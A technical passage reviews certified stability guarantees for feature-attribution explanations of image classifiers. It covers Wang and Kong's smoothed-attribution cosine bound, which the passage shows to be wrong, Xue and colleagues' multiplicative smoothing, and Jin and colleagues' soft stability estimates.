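### A bound on cosine similarity

Wang and Kong average the attribution map over noise spread evenly through a ball of radius r around the image. If a perturbation moves the image by less than 2r, the old ball and the new one overlap, and the shared region contributes equally to both averages. Only the unshared regions can make the smoothed maps h(x) and h(x + δ) differ. If no single map is longer than M, the difference is at most

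A = M × V_U / V_S,

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U the total volume that belongs to only one of the two. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps is at least

‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + A²).

The bound on the difference is correct, but the conclusion about the cosine is wrong. The formula gives the cosine for a change at right angles to h(x), and a change that also points slightly backwards turns the map further. If A is smaller than ‖h(x)‖, the true lower limit on the cosine is √(1 − A²/‖h(x)‖²). If A is larger, the map can reverse direction.

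The function f(x) = |x| shows the error with a single feature. Its gradient is −1 below zero and +1 above, so M = 1. Averaged over a radius of 1, the gradient is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and −0.1 at x = −0.1. The two maps have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1. In one dimension the balls are intervals of length 2, and the unshared parts have a total length of 0.4, which gives A = 0.2. With these values, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45 on the similarity.

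When A equals ‖h(x)‖, the published formula gives 0.71. Published values below 0.71 provide no guarantee. These include all the bounds in the main experiments, which range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. Values near 1 need only a small correction. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.87.

A high bound requires much more noise on large images, because balls in many dimensions overlap very little. For a perturbation of length 0.5 on ImageNet, Wang and Kong calculate that a bound of 0.9 requires a smoothing radius of about 75. This seems too low, because an average of maps cannot be longer than M, which limits their formula to 0.53 at that radius. Reaching 0.9 would take a radius above 300, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.8 in every pixel value.

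Wang and Kong checked their bound with 200,000 attacked images for each setting and found no violation. The bound nevertheless fails on a function as simple as |x|, so an unsuccessful search for violations is weak evidence that a bound holds.

In measurements that do not depend on the proof, smoothing raised the top-k intersection of IG under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.47 to 0.53 for an ordinary network. It lowered the intersection from 0.71 to 0.67 for a network already trained with Chen and colleagues' attribution penalty. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, smoothing hardly changed IG's localization score, which rose from 0.402 to 0.409.

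Wang and Kong compute a bound from 100,000 noisy samples by default, and they report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. With 50 steps per IG map, those 15 seconds would have to cover 5 million gradient evaluations, or over 300,000 a second on one consumer graphics card, so they probably used fewer samples or steps for the timing.

### Adding features to an explanation

Xue and colleagues use an attribution map to select features, such as the top 25% of image patches, and give the classifier only those, with the rest set to zero. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognises a goldfish from the selected patches. Adding one more patch of 28 × 28 pixels changes the prediction to an axolotl, so it would be a mistake to treat the selected patches as sufficient evidence for "goldfish".

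An explanation is called stable if adding features to it never changes the prediction. If the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, checking every possible addition would take 2^147 forward passes. The proof therefore covers additions of at most r features and relies on smoothing the classifier so that each addition can have only a small effect.

Multiplicative smoothing keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the classifier's outputs over many random selections. Adding a feature to the explanation can affect the output only in selections that keep that feature, where it can change a class probability by at most 1. The averaged probability therefore changes by at most λ per added feature.

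If r features join the explanation, the top class can lose at most λr and the runner-up can gain at most λr. The prediction cannot change as long as r is below

(p₁ − p₂) / 2λ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes. With λ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 1.4, so the guarantee covers one added patch.

A feature outside the explanation has a zero in the selection, so none of it should reach the classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to the selection would turn that zero into a small non-zero number and let part of the feature through, whereas multiplying by zero or one leaves the zero unchanged.

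Xue and colleagues also start from the whole image and guarantee that the prediction stays the same when the user removes up to r features that are not in the explanation. Together, the two guarantees cover every possible addition to the explanation if each covers at least half of the unselected features. With 147 unselected patches, each guarantee needs a radius of 74. Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, λ would have to be below 1/148, and the classifier would receive an average of 1.3 patches per input.

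At practical values of λ, the radius is small. It is at most two features when λ = 0.25 and at most four when λ = 0.125. The guarantee also requires the user to deploy the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate when λ is small. But the explanation and the guarantee then apply to the model in use, which removes the objection that they describe only a smooth surrogate. Xue and colleagues choose the random selections so that a limited number of them gives the exact average, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

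This kind of stability does not cover changes to the image. It applies to one fixed explanation, and a slightly different photograph could produce a completely different explanation. An explanation that selects every feature is also perfectly stable, because there are no features left to add.

### Estimating how often the prediction survives

Jin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a rate. Their measure, soft stability, is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the user adds a random set of up to r features. To estimate it, their stability certification algorithm draws N random additions, runs the classifier on each, and reports the share that leaves the prediction unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within e of the true rate if

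N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

For δ = e = 0.1, this gives N = 150, regardless of image or model size. One certificate takes 150 forward passes, plus one for the original explanation, and applies to the original, unsmoothed classifier.

A second version needs only 22 sampled additions. If none of them changes the prediction, the user can be 90% confident that at most 10% of all possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, their name for the guarantee of Xue and colleagues, but this certificate is much weaker than that guarantee. With 147 unselected patches and r = 2, there are 10,879 possible additions, and more than 1,000 of them could change the prediction without violating the certificate.

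At this radius, all 10,879 additions can be checked directly. This takes fewer passes than computing three IG maps, each averaged over 100 noisy copies, and the result is exact for the original classifier. Multiplicative smoothing with λ = 0.25 lowers accuracy and cannot certify a larger radius. At r = 3, however, a full check would have to try about 530,000 additions.

Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and 10,653 short texts. The soft certificates remained informative at radii where multiplicative smoothing certified nothing. On pictures, LIME and SHAP, which both work by removing features, had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them had higher rates than a random selection. The hard certificates differed little between methods. On text, the hard certificates were sometimes competitive at small radii, but only with heavy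 smoothing (λ = 0.125).

The larger radii are easy to misread because most of the possible additions to an explanation with 147 unselected patches contain between 60 and 90 patches. There are more ways to choose that many, so a random addition of "up to 100" patches contains about 74 on average, and raising the limit further hardly changes the rate.

Mild smoothing (λ = 0.5 or more) generally improved the stability rate, most of all on ResNets. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers, probably because their training already involves hiding parts of the input. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ. The proof assumes that the explanation's distance from the decision boundary does not change. If λ = 0.5 and smoothing also halves that distance, the bound does not improve.

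The soft guarantee covers only random additions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be insufficient in high-stakes settings, because an adversary could choose one of the rare additions that change the prediction.
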